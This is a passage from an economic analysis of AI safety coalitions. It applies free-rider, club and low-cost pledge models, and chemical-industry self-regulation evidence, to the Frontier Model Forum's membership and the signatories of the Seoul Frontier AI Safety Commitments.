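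Röller, Siebert and Tombak (2007), in *Why Firms Form (or do not Form) RJVs*, studied American research joint ventures and found that firms were more likely to join together if they were similar in size. This fits the club account, because a large firm gives up an advantage when it shares research with a small rival, and can increase its market share by leaving that rival out. If AI developers behave the same way, a coalition of the largest firms should be slow to admit a much smaller firm.

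However, small firms may also have been less interested in joining large ones, perhaps because they feared losing their best ideas to a stronger partner. Data on who took part can't show whether this was so, and an AI coalition's membership list has the same limitation.

The benefit that members keep to themselves may be collusion rather than knowledge. Sovinsky found that after a change in American antitrust policy, the probability of joining a research venture fell by 41% among makers of computers and semiconductors, 34% in telecommunications and 33% in petroleum refining. The pattern is consistent with firms having used some ventures to collude. Bloch's model rules this out by assuming that members compete as they did before joining. An AI safety coalition whose members discussed release dates could raise the same suspicion, even if their concern about safety were sincere.

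### Whether safety knowledge is like a cost saving

All of this theory is about knowledge that makes production cheaper, and some safety knowledge does that. If one developer designs a good test of whether a model helps with biological weapons, five others can avoid paying to design their own. A warning about a new jailbreak may help a firm avoid an emergency fix and customer complaints.

The savings are probably small next to the cost of building and running a frontier model, and the smaller they are, the less members gain by excluding a rival. In the six-firm example with A at 41, each of five members earns 13% more by refusing the sixth firm than by admitting it. With A at 1,000, where savings are tiny compared with the market, the difference is 0.6%. An antitrust complaint or a week of bad press could easily cost more than that. A developer therefore seems unlikely to shut out a rival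 merely to deny it a cheaper test. The motive would be stronger if members also exchanged information with wider commercial value, such as what their unreleased models can do.

A more basic difference is that a firm can benefit when its rivals become safer. In Bloch's model, any knowledge that reaches a competitor hurts the firms that already have it. But OpenAI and Google would also suffer from a serious accident at xAI, so they have a reason to want xAI to know what they know. Suppose the sixth firm's ignorance harms each of the five members by h, measured in the same units as the tables. They will then admit the firm as soon as h exceeds 3, the amount each member loses by admitting it.

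In the example, publishing everything instead would leave each member with a g of 5, compared with 6 if the firm joins and contributes its own knowledge. Members who worry about an outsider's safety should therefore prefer to recruit it, unless it has nothing to teach them or publication would also help people who want to misuse the models.

Safety coalitions also impose duties, which raise members' costs. If a duty adds d to every member's unit cost, each of five members in the example loses 2d, and the outsider gains 5d because its rivals are less competitive. With all six inside, each loses only d. A heavy duty therefore gives members a reason to want everyone in and the outsider a reason to stay out. The table shows the size of duty at which each side's preference changes, using the example's cost units, in which one more member saves a firm 1.

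| Share that leaks to the outsider | Members refuse the sixth firm if the duty costs less than | The sixth firm declines if the duty costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4.17 |
| 1/4 | 2 | 3.17 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 2.17 |
| 3/4 | 0 | 1.17 |
| 1 | They never refuse | 0.17 |

Coalitions should refuse applicants most often when they share valuable secrets and ask little of their members. Firms should decline to join most often when the duties are heavy and the results are public. The exact thresholds depend on the example's assumptions, including identical firms and a straight-line demand curve, but the direction of both effects probably holds more generally.

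The same firm can also be outside the coalition for opposite reasons, depending on how much of the gains leak. With a duty of 2.5, the members refuse the sixth firm if nothing leaks, the firm joins if a quarter of the gains leak, and it declines to join if half of them leak.

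## The low-cost pledge account of large coalitions

Sixteen developers initially signed the Seoul commitments, many more than the three members in the standard free-rider model. According to the low-cost pledge account, many firms sign because they gain from being seen to sign and give up little. The gain may be goodwill, a place at a summit or a defence in a later lawsuit. They give up little because the terms require only what they already do, or because nobody will check whether they do more.

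The account can hold even if companies sign in good faith. A year later, a company may decide that meeting a product deadline matters more than keeping a promise nobody is checking.

### When signing pays

Let R be what a firm gains from being seen to sign and C the extra cost of keeping the promise. Let d be the chance that somebody detects a breach and P the penalty if they do. A firm that signs and complies earns R − C, while one that signs and doesn't comply expects R − dP. It will choose the cheaper course, so it signs when

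R > min(C, dP)

and keeps its promise when C is no greater than dP.

Suppose ten firms each gain 4.5 from signing and face a penalty of 10 if caught. Complying costs the most careful firm 1, the next 2, and so on up to 10 for the least careful.

| Chance of detection | Expected penalty | Firms that sign | Firms that comply | Share of signatories that comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
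| 40% | 4 | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| 25% | 2.5 | 10 | 2 | 20% |

With a 60% chance of detection, the expected penalty for breaking the promise exceeds the value of signing, so only firms that can comply easily sign. Once the expected penalty falls below 4.5, even the least careful firm gains by signing and ignoring the terms. The number of signatories jumps abruptly from four to ten because R and P are the same for every firm. If they varied, the number would rise more gradually as monitoring weakened.

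The six newcomers are the firms for which safety costs the most. This is *adverse selection*, in which a programme attracts the firms its sponsors least want. *Moral hazard* is a separate problem, in which members relax after joining, as two of the firms do when the chance of detection falls to 25%.

R would probably not stay at 4.5 if the public knew how few signatories complied. If people discounted a signature by the share of signatories that break their word, R would drop to 0.9 in the last row and no firm would sign. The account therefore holds only if the public can't tell who complies. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), describe how an industry code can act as a "smoke screen" that makes careful and careless firms look alike. Such a code can also serve as a kind of insurance, since a member that has an accident can say it followed accepted practice.

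### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

King and Lenox studied Responsible Care, a code that the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, launched in October 1989. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. Jennifer Nash finds that trade associations impose such codes only in industries the public distrusts.

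The association made Responsible Care a condition of membership. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no emission levels. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste but set no amount, and King and Lenox point out that a firm could meet it by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. The association had never expelled a member for noncompliance, and one of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". In the inequality, both d and P were close to zero.

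King and Lenox used the US government's register of toxic emissions to follow 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry. They then examined which firms took part and whether those firms improved faster than the rest.

Members tended to be larger, better known and more concentrated in chemicals, so they had more to lose from the industry's bad name. They were also dirtier than other firms in the same line of business, and more of them worked in dirty lines of business. Their dirtiness is weaker evidence of adverse selection than it seems. The association dates back to 1872, so many of its 1990 members had presumably joined before Responsible Care existed and can't have joined to hide behind it. Firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 are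 a better test. They were also dirtier than firms that stayed out, although the estimated effect was about half as large.

Members also improved more slowly than non-members. After 1990, non-members' annual rate of reduction in toxic emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by about two. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the firms outside it. When they compared each firm only with its own record, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant, partly because few firms joined or left in those years. It is therefore safer to conclude that Responsible Care did not speed up its members' improvement than that it slowed them down.

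A firm's reasons for joining could still distort the comparison. If companies joined because they were struggling to cut pollution, members would improve slowly even if the programme helped them. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution*, addressed this by using facts about a firm's other plants. Local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey, for instance, may lead Dow to join, but it shouldn't directly change emissions at a Dow plant in Louisiana. Across 2,735 plents between 1988 and 2001, they found no evidence that membership reduced pollution relative to plant size. In several versions of the analysis, joining raised members' toxic air pollution by 7–9%, enough to cancel about a year of the average plant's progress.

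Responsible Care is, however, a poor example of a *large* coalition. Only 130 of the roughly 1,500 firms in the sample belonged in 1990, and 160 in 1996. These were big firms that owned about a third of the facilities, but more than 1,300 companies stayed out even though the programme punished nobody. Belonging to a trade association probably costs more than signing a pledge, and many small firms had no public reputation to protect. The study supports the low-cost pledge account much better on compliance than on coalition size.

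### Expulsions and audits

*Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (Lenox and Nash, 2003) compared four trade-association programmes, using data on more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. Members were dirtier than non-members in at least one programme and cleaner in another. The programmes that avoided adverse selection had expelled members that broke the rules, according to *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003). Lenox presents the link between expulsion and avoiding adverse selection as speculation, and with only four programmes to compare, something else about those industries could explain the difference.

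Lenox also describes outsiders that the inequality leaves out. Some firms clean up on their own and stay off the list, partly because being listed with the other members could damage their reputation. For such a firm, R is negative. Its absence is not evidence of a poor safety record, and a list that attracts careless firms may drive careful ones away.

Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash argue that voluntary programmes can work if someone checks that members comply. In their view, a programme's good name benefits only its members, which gives them a reason to protect it, and audits can stop them from shirking. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), they studied ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management that relies on outside auditors. Among more than 3,000 American facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act, certified facilities reduced their emissions more than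 uncertified ones. The result held after they accounted for each facility's past record and the possibility that better facilities chose to seek certification.

Responsible Care later provided a test of the same idea. The trade association, by then renamed the American Chemistry Council, responded to criticism by overhauling the programme and requiring outside certification from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants owned by members and non-members before and after the change. On average, certification had no detectable effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents either, at 1,136 facilities.

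These results suggest that audits alone are not enough, though they don't refute Potoski and Prakash. An audit raises d, but if a firm that fails one has little to fear, dP stays small and the firm's choice doesn't change. What the auditor checks also matters, since a company can have every required procedure in place and still pollute. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, published by the Tuck School of Business, King writes that effective programmes combine impartial checks with outside pressure, either from campaign groups or the threat of regulation. The American nuclear industry's safety body had both. It could pass its findings to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

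### Agreements made under threat of regulation

A government can also threaten a whole industry instead of individual members. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson 2003; journal version 2008) models an industry that will face an emissions tax unless it meets a target by itself. If the industry meets the target, every firm escapes the tax, including firms that did nothing to help.

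Their two-firm example extends to six. Each firm emits 10 units and earns 100, and cutting n units costs it n². The government wants 18 fewer units in total and will charge a tax of 6 per unit if the firms don't deliver. Under the tax, each firm would cut three units, pay 42 in tax and be left with 49.

Three firms can meet the target alone by cutting six units each, and each then earns 64. If one of them left, the other two would have to cut nine units each and would earn only 19, so they would rather pay the tax. The agreement would collapse, and the firm that left would earn 49 instead of 64. In a group of four, each member earns 79.75, but any one of them could leave and earn 100 while the other three carried on. The agreement therefore holds with exactly three members, and the three outsiders cut nothing and earn 100 each.

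Dawson and Segerson prove that, when firms are identical, some group will always be willing to meet the target, and that the only stable group is the smallest one whose members do at least as well as under the tax. Free-riding doesn't stop the industry from meeting the target, but it raises the cost. In the six-firm example, the cuts cost 108 in total, twice what they would if all six firms shared them equally. The agreement may also never start, because no firm gains by volunteering alone.

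The threat has to be believable. If the firms see only a 50% chance that the tax will follow a failure, the agreement needs four members instead of three. Below about 18%, even a group of all six would rather risk the tax. McEvoy and Stranlund (2007), in *Costly Enforcement of Voluntary Environmental Agreements with Industries*, add that somebody has to enforce a voluntary agreement and pay for it. If the tax is certain but enforcement costs each member 20, the example again needs four members.

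Whether a subset of firms does all the work or many firms sign and do little seems to depend on what the government rewards. In Dawson and Segerson's model, the regulator looks only at total emissions, so signing achieves nothing unless some firms cut theirs. If officials are instead more lenient with any firm that signs, the threat of regulation raises R and more firms join. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, found evidence of this in 33/50, a voluntary American government programme on toxic chemicals. Regulators scrutinised participating companies less, and expecting this encouraged companies to join.

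Responsible Care may have contained both kinds of member. A later paper by Lenox, *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, presents evidence that chemical firms took part to sustain a programme that helped the whole industry, rather than for a benefit reserved for members. This evidence counts against the low-cost pledge account, in which a firm signs for the benefit it gets from its own signature. It fits the Dawson and Segerson model better, with large firms such as Dow and DuPont as the members that had too much to lose if the programme failed.

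### How to recognise a low-cost pledge

A long list of signatories alone doesn't favour this account, because the free-rider account also predicts many members when duties are modest. The two accounts differ on how members behave after joining. The free-rider account predicts that members of a modest agreement will keep to it and do somewhat more than outsiders, while the low-cost pledge account predicts that compliance will be uneven and that signatories will behave much like non-signatories of similar size and capability.

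The account also predicts that firms will comply more when outsiders can check. Anyone can check whether a Seoul signatory has published a safety framework, but few people can check whether the firm held back a model because of it. If the account is right, most signatories will publish something, but their practice will vary much more. This prediction has to be checked against the firms' records.

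The chemical studies show that comparing signatories with non-signatories can mislead. Large developers are more likely to sign and can afford bigger safety teams, so a simple comparison would overstate the pledge's effect. A small difference between the groups could mean that signatories did nothing new, or that non-signatories copied them or were pressured to match them.

Timing is weaker evidence for distinguishing the two accounts. Under the pledge account, much of the reward for signing comes from the event itself, so firms should sign together on the day of a summit, and few should sign later unless there is another event. Under the club account, firms should join more slowly and at more scattered times, because members vet applicants and outsiders apply as they fall behind. But a convenor may hold back the announcement until enough firms have agreed, which would make months of hard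 bargaining look like a rush to sign.

The other accounts predict that demanding duties will drive firms away, but this one predicts that only if the duties are enforced. If the cost of complying doubles for all ten firms in the example, the number of signatories falls from four to two when the chance of detection is 60%. When the chance is 25%, all ten firms still sign, but only one complies.

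## Who joined the Frontier Model Forum and who stayed out

The Frontier Model Forum is the hardest of the three coalitions to join. Members pay fees, applicants must show that they qualify, and members keep some of what they learn from one another private. The predictions of the free-rider and club accounts should therefore differ more for the Forum than for a pledge that any developer can sign. Whether they do depends on details that a membership list leaves out, such as what the founders asked for, what membership costs and whether anyone applied.

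### The founding terms

Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the joint announcement of 26 July 2023, lists three conditions for membership. A member had to develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to making them safe, and contribute to the Forum's projects and upkeep. The four founders said they would welcome any organisation that met these conditions.

The first condition made little sense as written. A frontier model had to be more capable than the most advanced existing models, but any deployed model is itself an existing model. Read strictly, the definition could fit at most one company at a time, yet the Forum had four founders. Somebody had to judge which companies were close enough to the frontier, and a company such as Meta could not tell from the text whether it would qualify.

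The public welcome weakens one of the five possible explanations for a firm's absence, that nobody asked it to join. Any developer that followed the news in July 2023 knew that the Forum existed and roughly what it required. A firm that qualified but never applied had, in a sense, declined. But it may have held back because it expected a refusal, in which case the members were partly responsible for its absence even though they never rejected it.

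For some months the Forum also had no application process. According to its first tax return, republished on the website Siviq, the Forum hired its executive director in October 2023 and its first other employee in March 2024. It wrote its criteria for new members and set up a way to apply during the financial year the return covers, July 2023 to June 2024.

### Two entrants in May 2024 and none since

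Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, two months after the Forum hired its first employee. This timing suggests that the ten-month wait was due to the Forum being unable to handle applications until around then, rather than to free-riding or exclusion. Meta may still have hesitated, or the founders may have kept it waiting, but the length of the delay is poor evidence for either.

The membership terms had also become easier. When the Frontier Model Forum announced the new members, it said they had to show that they were "actively building toward or deploying" frontier models and had a record of building safety measures into development. Under the new wording, a company still working on its first frontier model could join.

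Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the Forum would let Meta continue its work on a safer and more open AI ecosystem, with a focus on best practices. David Zapolsky, Amazon's general counsel, spoke of advancing science and standards with industry partners. Neither explained why his company was joining then rather than at the start, and neither mentioned information that only members would get.

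On the free-rider account, a firm that has stayed out should join later only if something changes. Both companies joined in May 2024, after the terms had changed and while the Seoul summit was putting pressure on them to make public safety promises. Their entry is therefore consistent with the account, but it is weak evidence for it.

Of the six members, only Meta had no large financial tie to another. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, and Google had invested in Anthropic. Amazon completed a $4 billion investment in Anthropic in March 2024, two months before it joined the Forum. A firm has less reason to exclude a rival that it partly owns or that finances it. The club models leave this out because they treat every firm as an independent competitor.

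No other developer has joined since. In November 2026 the Forum released a method for rating jailbreaks. The Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* includes supportive statements from executives at Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta is the only member without one. This is not evidence that Meta has left, since it may have had no part in the project or may not have sent a quotation.

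No firm has announced its departure, but this is limited evidence of internal stability because members promise to fund the Forum for at least three years. If that promise applied to the founders from the start, none of them could have left before July 2026 without breaking it. All four contributed statements in November, so they seem to have stayed after they were free to leave. For Amazon and Meta the three years end in May 2027, and whether Meta renews will be a better test of internal stability than anything that has happened so far.

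### What an applicant has to show

The Frontier Model Forum now groups its criteria under capability, safety record and willingness to contribute. In practice an applicant has to do five things:

- It must provide evidence that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or to deploy them at scale.
- It must acknowledge publicly that these models pose risks to public safety and to society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing them.
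- It must show that it assesses the safety of its models throughout their life, and that these assessments may delay or suspend a release.
- It must show that it supports safety research, including evaluations by third parties and independent studies of AI's effects on society.
- It must commit to taking part in workshops and other activities and to funding the Forum's safety work for three years or more.

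Only the last of these criteria involves a number. A company has to show that a safety review could delay a release, but it doesn't need to have delayed one. "Support" for outside research might mean running a large grant programme or giving a few academics access to a model. A developer with a functioning safety team could probably meet most of the criteria with documents it already has.

Some firms may find it harder to acknowledge the risks of AI than to meet the other membership requirements. The statement takes little effort to write, but for a company whose executives call fears about AI exaggerated, or which opposes laws based on those fears, the main drawback of joining is political, because critics could quote the statement against it.

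The Forum's published criteria cover admission but don't describe any later check that members still qualify, or a way to expel those that don't. The chemical industry's Responsible Care program had the same weakness in its early years. The Forum does at least examine firms before admitting them, which should make it harder for a careless developer to use membership to look responsible.

### Fees and votes

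The Forum collected exactly $2 million in membership dues in its first financial year, according to the return on Siviq. If only the four founders paid, that would be $500,000 each, which matches the estimated average for six members in the 2025 financial year, so the fee may be flat. The first year's accounts also show that the Forum was still owed exactly $500,000 at the end of June 2024, which could be one member's unpaid fee. The flat fee is an inference, because the return doesn't list fees by member and Amazon and Meta had joined six weeks before the year ended. If all six had paid equally by then, the fee would have been about $333,000.

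Under a flat fee, Anthropic would pay as much as Google, whereas Sematech charged most of its members a share of their sales. A member would pay $1.5 million over three years, which might make a small start-up hesitate but would be negligible for xAI.

The Forum spent $1.03 million, about half of its first year's income. It was new and had hardly any staff, so it probably could not spend the rest yet. That is a likelier explanation for the surplus than a fee set high to keep firms out, as in Yi's argument. About a fifth of the spending went on lawyers, which is unsurprising for a body that brings direct competitors together and was writing its founding documents.

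The return also offers evidence about who decides whether to admit a firm. In it, the Forum wrote that voting members have "the exclusive right to appoint members", which could mean members of the Forum or of its board. It probably means board members, because the sentence answers a question on the form about who elects the board. In another answer, the Forum reported that no governance decisions need its members' approval. Most likely, the board admits new members or supervises the staff who do.

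The difference is small for an outsider, because each member appoints one director. At the end of June 2024 the board had five voting directors, apparently the executive director and one person from each founder. By the time of its 2025 annual report, the Frontier Model Forum listed six directors, one from each member, and most worked in policy or public affairs. An application from xAI would therefore go to a board that includes OpenAI's head of national security policy. xAI's founder, Elon Musk, sued OpenAI in 2024. If one director can block an applicant, the lawsuit could affect xAI's chances more than any factor in the economic models.

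### The firms outside

Under the Forum's 12-month definition of the frontier, a firm qualifies on capability if its best model outperforms every model at least a year older, so it is possible to estimate when each absent developer could have joined. The reasons in the table are inferences from dates and capabilities rather than the firms' own explanations, and a statement from a firm or a leaked application could overturn any of them.

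| Developer | Likely reason for absence in July 2023 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Did not qualify, as it had released no model | Has met the capability test; it declined, did not apply, or met with a refusal |
| Nvidia | Did not qualify, as it mainly sold chips | Uncertain; it now trains open models of its own |
| Apple | Did not qualify, as it had no public general-purpose model | Uncertain; it may count as deploying a frontier model |
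| Mistral | Did not qualify, as it had released no model | Probably falls short on capability |
| Cohere and IBM | Probably did not qualify, as their models trailed GPT-4 | Probably fall short on capability |
| DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers | Did not qualify | DeepSeek, at least, has met the capability test; members have strong reasons not to admit it |
| Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab | Did not exist | Would first have to show frontier capability |

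xAI is the most informative case. Its Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, clearly outperformed anything that had been in wide use a year earlier, so capability has not been the obstacle since then at the latest. The fee can't be the obstacle either. The duties might be, but xAI signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 and so had already promised to publish a safety framework, which is close to what the Forum asks for. The free-rider account needs a firm that avoids a real cost by staying out, and it is hard to find one here.

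Alternatively, the members may not want xAI, or xAI may believe they don't. The Forum's board would have to decide whether xAI's safety record was good enough, and outsiders couldn't tell an honest rejection on those grounds from an attempt to hold back a competitor. A third possible explanation is bad relations between Musk and OpenAI, which have little to do with spillovers or excludable benefits.

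We can learn less from the absence of Mistral, Cohere and IBM. All three signed at Seoul, so they don't object to safety pledges in general. Their models have mostly trailed the leaders by about a year or more, so they are borderline under the Forum's definition or fall outside it. That definition allows either ordinary benchmarks or tests of dangerous capabilities, so a borderline firm's chances may depend on which tests the Forum chooses. IBM also founded a separate alliance with Meta in late 2023. A firm could evidently belong to both groups, since Meta joined the Forum five months later. ITPro's *Meta and IBM launch new AI alliance, but where's Google and Microsoft?* had suggested that Forum membership might explain why the Forum's founders were missing from the alliance.

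Apple might qualify for membership only because the Forum's present wording includes the words "or deploy". According to crossentropyhq's *frontier club down to three*, an unsigned blog post and therefore weak evidence, Apple is building the new version of Siri on Google's Gemini under a long-term contract. If so, Apple will deploy a frontier model it did not develop, at a scale few companies can match. But Apple would have less to contribute than a developer, and Google can pass any warnings about Gemini to Apple directly.

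Whether Chinese developers join depends little on their own preferences. The published criteria don't mention nationality, and DeepSeek has passed the capability test at least once, because its R1, released in January 2025, outperformed any model a year older. But American members may be unsure whether they could legally send a Chinese company details of how to make a model produce something dangerous. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, the published version of his testimony to Congress, called for clearer guidance on what security information firms may share under antitrust and export control law. Several members also accuse Chinese developers of copying their models and use the Forum to detect it, so it would be odd to invite those developers to join.

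Only xAI's absence since 2025 looks like a good test of the free-rider and club accounts. The other absences mostly reflect timing, capability, or a combination of law and geopolitics that would keep a firm out regardless of the coalition's economics.

### What outsiders can use

The Frontier Model Forum's briefs and technical reports are free to anyone. The Forum kept publishing them after March 2025, when its members signed an agreement to share information privately. Its list of publications shows ten briefs and no technical reports in the 20 months from its launch to the agreement, then eight briefs and all five technical reports in the following 16 months. Private sharing seems to have added to the public work rather than replaced it. The comparison is crude, because the Forum had more staff in the later period and a count of documents can't show what members left out of them.

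Outsiders can also benefit from the research grants of the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million programme. Its first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients for work on biosafety tests, dangerous capabilities and deceptive behaviour in models. A second round, in November 2025, gave more than $5.2 million to 11. The Meridian Institute ran the fund at first, and the Forum took over after Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing.

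The Frontier Model Forum doesn't list Amazon or Meta among the fund's supporters, perhaps because the fund began before they joined. They can use the fund's results on the same terms as xAI, which also paid nothing. Members can therefore free-ride in the strict sense too, and Amazon and Meta appear to have contributed less to this public good than the other four members.

Even here, not everything is freely available. One grant paid Nemesys Insights to develop about 1,000 prompts for testing whether a model helps with bacterial weapons. At the end of 2025, the test set was still awaiting a review of whether releasing it would be dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* describes a similar expert review of all material on cyber threats before publication. Outsiders who can't get a test set are at a disadvantage whether members withheld it to protect the public or to protect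 their lead.

### What stays inside

The March 2025 agreement covers vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data; threats, such as the identity and methods of people trying to steal or manipulate a model; and capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to act autonomously. All six members are parties to the agreement, but it is voluntary and separate from membership, and Meserole calls it a "side agreement".

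According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, members have exchanged all three kinds of information, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They have also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The update gives no figures, such as the number of jailbreaks shared or how often each firm contributed, so readers can't tell whether six companies share warnings every week or only two do so occasionally.

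The club account's predictions depend on how much members learn, and a voluntary exchange has its own free-rider problem. Each member would like to receive the others' jailbreaks without disclosing its own embarrassing failures, and nothing in the published description obliges a firm to contribute a minimum amount. The research on joint ventures suggested that sharing results without agreeing on effort can weaken the incentive to do research, and that may apply here.

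The November 2026 framework for rating jailbreaks shows roughly what members share with outsiders and what they keep to themselves. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, compares it to CVSS, the standard method of scoring software vulnerabilities. Assessors score a jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how broad that capability is, and how easy the jailbreak is to use and to discover. The method is public, and anyone could comment on it until 21 December. Members can share information about particular jailbreaks through the private channel, which outsiders cannot access.

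The timing counts against the idea that private information drew firms in. Amazon and Meta joined ten months before members signed the agreement. They may have expected something of the kind, because in 2023 the founders had promised secure ways of sharing information, and when the two companies joined, the Forum described its members as already sharing lessons. But if the private channel were a strong attraction, some developer would probably have joined after it opened, and none did. Either the benefit was too small to attract anyone, or members turned applicants away, or the only developers that wanted it could not qualify.

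The Frontier Model Forum also planned to test sharing information with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers. A coalition trying to keep rivals behind would not offer them its most valuable excludable benefit. The plan fits better with the version of the club account in which an outsider's accidents harm members, so members want to share what they know with outsiders.

That variant predicts that members would rather recruit the outsider than give it information without getting anything back. The pilot could be a compromise if the outsider has to share its own findings in return. A company like xAI could then get the main private benefit without paying the fee or needing the board to approve its safety record. In his June 2026 testimony, Meserole mentioned only members as parties to the agreement. If the pilot goes ahead, the list of invited companies will be more informative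 than the membership list, because it will show which companies the members trust, regardless of fees or formal criteria.

### Protecting members' models from copying

In April 2026, a Bloomberg story carried by the Hindustan Times as *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* described a more commercial use of the Forum. The three companies were sharing information through it to detect *adversarial distillation*, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a rival's model in breach of the rival's terms. The story relied on unnamed sources, but OpenAI confirmed its participation. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. The story does not name the other three members as participants, so the arrangement may involve only half the Forum.

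The companies have both a safety argument and a financial one for it. Meserole explained to Congress that distillation transfers a model's capabilities without its safeguards, and that anyone can misuse the copy if its developer releases it openly. US officials estimate that unauthorised distillation costs Silicon Valley's AI companies billions of dollars in profit a year, according to a person familiar with the findings. If warnings from the Forum saved one member $1 million, a thousandth of $1 billion, they would be worth about twice the estimated annual fee.

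This changes how much members appear to gain from belonging. Information that protects revenue, unlike the small savings on safety tests, could make a developer care who else is in the club, and members can easily keep it from outsiders.

Members should want to share this information with every developer whose model is comparable to theirs, including xAI or Mistral if they qualify. Suppose OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all learn to block a Chinese developer's accounts. The developer can then copy the best model whose owner hasn't been warned. If that model is nearly as good as theirs, the copy will be too, and the three companies will face the same cheap competitor. If it is much weaker, they have little reason to care whether its owner is included.

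The case for keeping out suspected copiers is much stronger. The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying* reports that Anthropic has identified DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax as copiers. If those companies learned how members detect copying, they could avoid detection, and the information would lose most of its value. In the standard club models, members can still use knowledge that leaks to an outsider, and they lose only their lead. Here a leak would destroy most of the benefit, so even members with no interest in weakening a rival would have to exclude suspected copiers.

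OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride on the capabilities" of American developers. This complaint differs from the one in the free-rider account because OpenAI is accusing DeepSeek of taking the product. The Forum's response to OpenAI's complaint makes the Forum look more like a club, at least from Beijing.

### How well the accounts fit

The free-rider account is right that firms that pay nothing can get much of what Forum members pay for, and there is no sign that members have tried to stop this. But the account also holds that outsiders stay out to avoid the burdens of membership, and the known burdens are light. The fee is trivial for a frontier developer, and most of the criteria cover things that large developers already do or have promised elsewhere. The account therefore predicts that nearly every qualified firm will join, and it doesn't explain why xAI has not.

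The club account describes the Forum's rules well. Incumbents sit on the board, applicants must satisfy them, and members share private information that has become more valuable over time. But there is no clear evidence that members keep rivals out, as the account predicts. Nobody has documented a refused application. The Forum relaxed its capability criterion after the founding, whereas members trying to exclude rivals would have tightened it. It has also discussed extending its private information-sharing to non-members. The best evidence for exclusion concerns Chinese developers, but export controls and accusations of copying explain their absence as much as competition does.

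This evidence suggests that the Forum is organized as a club, but until 2025 it had little worth withholding from non-members. Its members may have joined mainly for reasons closer to the low-cost pledge account, such as a reputation for responsibility and a say in how the industry defines good practice. Those benefits would be worth $500,000 a year to a large developer even if it never received a useful warning.

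The Forum's size might seem to fit the club model better than the standard free-rider model. The free-rider model predicts three members, close to the four founders. In the club model, the larger group has about (3n + 1)/4 members when n firms could join. In July 2023 one might have counted five candidates (the four founders and Meta), for which the formula gives exactly four members. Today one might count eight (the six members plus xAI and DeepSeek), for which it gives 6.25, which rounds to six.

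Both matches depend on choosing the candidates after seeing who joined. If Amazon counts as a candidate in 2023, the prediction rises from four to five. If Alibaba and Moonshot count today, it rises from six to eight. The free-rider model is no more constrained, since different cost curves or lighter duties can produce a coalition of two, three or six. Small whole numbers are also easy to match, and because some members have financial ties to each other, the six may have made fewer than six independent decisions to join.

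A much simpler rule, that qualified firms join, explains the founding as well as either model. In July 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were developing the strongest models, and Microsoft was deploying OpenAI's at scale. These facts explain why the four came together and a company with no model did not, without any theory of free-riding or exclusion. The rule starts to fail only in 2025, when DeepSeek and then xAI passed the capability test but neither became a member. Any explanation of the Forum's membership has to account for those two absences. So far the most plausible reasons seem to be export controls and a feud between founders, both of which are outside the economic models.

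## Who signed the Seoul commitments and who kept them

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments have no fees, entry criteria or board of member firms. If developers sign safety promises because signing requires little of them, the evidence should therefore be easier to find here than in the Frontier Model Forum. It is also fairly easy to see which signatories published the safety framework they promised.

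### The twenty signatories

The British and South Korean governments announced the first sixteen signatories on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. Nine were American. South Korea and the United Arab Emirates had two each, and Canada, China and France had one each. Four more companies joined in February 2025.

| Signatory | Country | Type of firm | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
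| Anthropic | US | Frontier developer | Published before signing |
| Google | US | Frontier developer | Published before signing |
| OpenAI | US | Frontier developer | Published before signing |
| Amazon | US | Retail and cloud company | Published |
| Meta | US | Social media company | Published |
| Microsoft | US | Software and cloud company | Published |
| xAI | US | Frontier developer | Published, at first as a draft |
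| Cohere | Canada | Developer of models for businesses | Published |
| G42 | UAE | Technology group | Published |
| Naver | South Korea | Search company | Published |
| IBM | US | Business software and services | Summary of existing practices only |
| Samsung Electronics | South Korea | Electronics maker | Framework for on-device AI only |
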